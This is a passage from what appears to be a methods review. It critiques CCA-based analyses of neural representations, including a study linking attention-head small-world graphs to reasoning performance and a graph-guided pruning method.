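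On Caltech-101, an image collection with very uneven class sizes, CCA lowered one encoder's accuracy from 86.3% to 55.2%. CCA kept all of that encoder's dimensions, so the drop did not come from discarding useful features. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the largest classes dominate the covariances used for whitening, and accuracy did fall as they made the training class sizes more unequal. This again suggests that whitening, rather than agreement, is the main influence on the results.

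### Attention heads and reasoning

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, parts that determine which other words the layer draws on when it processes a word. Huang and colleagues took each head's query vector, which it uses to look up other words, and averaged it over the model's answer to each of 400 reasoning puzzles. For each pair of heads, they kept the components holding 99% of the variance and ran CCA. They scored the pair by summing atanh(ρ), which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, over all the canonical correlations.

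They then formed a graph by linking the highest-scoring quarter of pairs. Its small-world index is high when heads form tight clusters but short paths connect the whole graph. The index compares the graph with random ones in which every head has the same number of links, so a value of 1 means no difference from random.

The small-world index rose with performance. Across six models on the easier puzzles, it ranged from 0.92 for Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest, to 1.82 for Qwen3-14B, the strongest. Across seven training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.68 to 1.01 as the model improved. A value below 1 means less small-world structure than a random network has, so most of the checkpoints lacked the organisation that the study associates with reasoning.

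Chance agreement is a serious problem for the links. With 400 Gaussian inputs, two unrelated heads that keep 25 components each would score about 5.5, and two that keep 50 each would score about 16. A truly shared direction with a correlation of 0.95 adds only 1.8. The links could therefore mostly reflect how many components each head keeps. Comparing the graph with random graphs probably removes part of this effect, because heads with many components would have many links in both. Subtracting each pair's average score over shuffled questions before drawing the links would correct for the effect more directly.

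The relation with reasoning is also weaker than it looks. The better models tend to be larger, and almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with performance across seven checkpoints of one model. Comparing models of the same size and training length would be more informative.

Huang and colleagues provide a further test by pruning, which means deleting weights to make a model smaller. Their method deletes fewer weights from heads whose links lie mostly within one cluster. With 70% of the weights removed from Qwen3-8B, it gave a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 20.1, compared with 30.1 under uniform pruning. The method uses the graph to decide how much to prune each layer, and then how much to prune each head within it. Neither step improved on uniform pruning when used alone, with a perplexity of 30.3 for the layer step and 40.1 for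 the head step.

The full method also did best on the other five models, so the graph seems to contain useful information about where to prune. But the experiment does not show that this information comes from canonical correlations. Rebuilding the graph from CKA scores, or from just the number of components each head keeps, would show how much CCA contributes.
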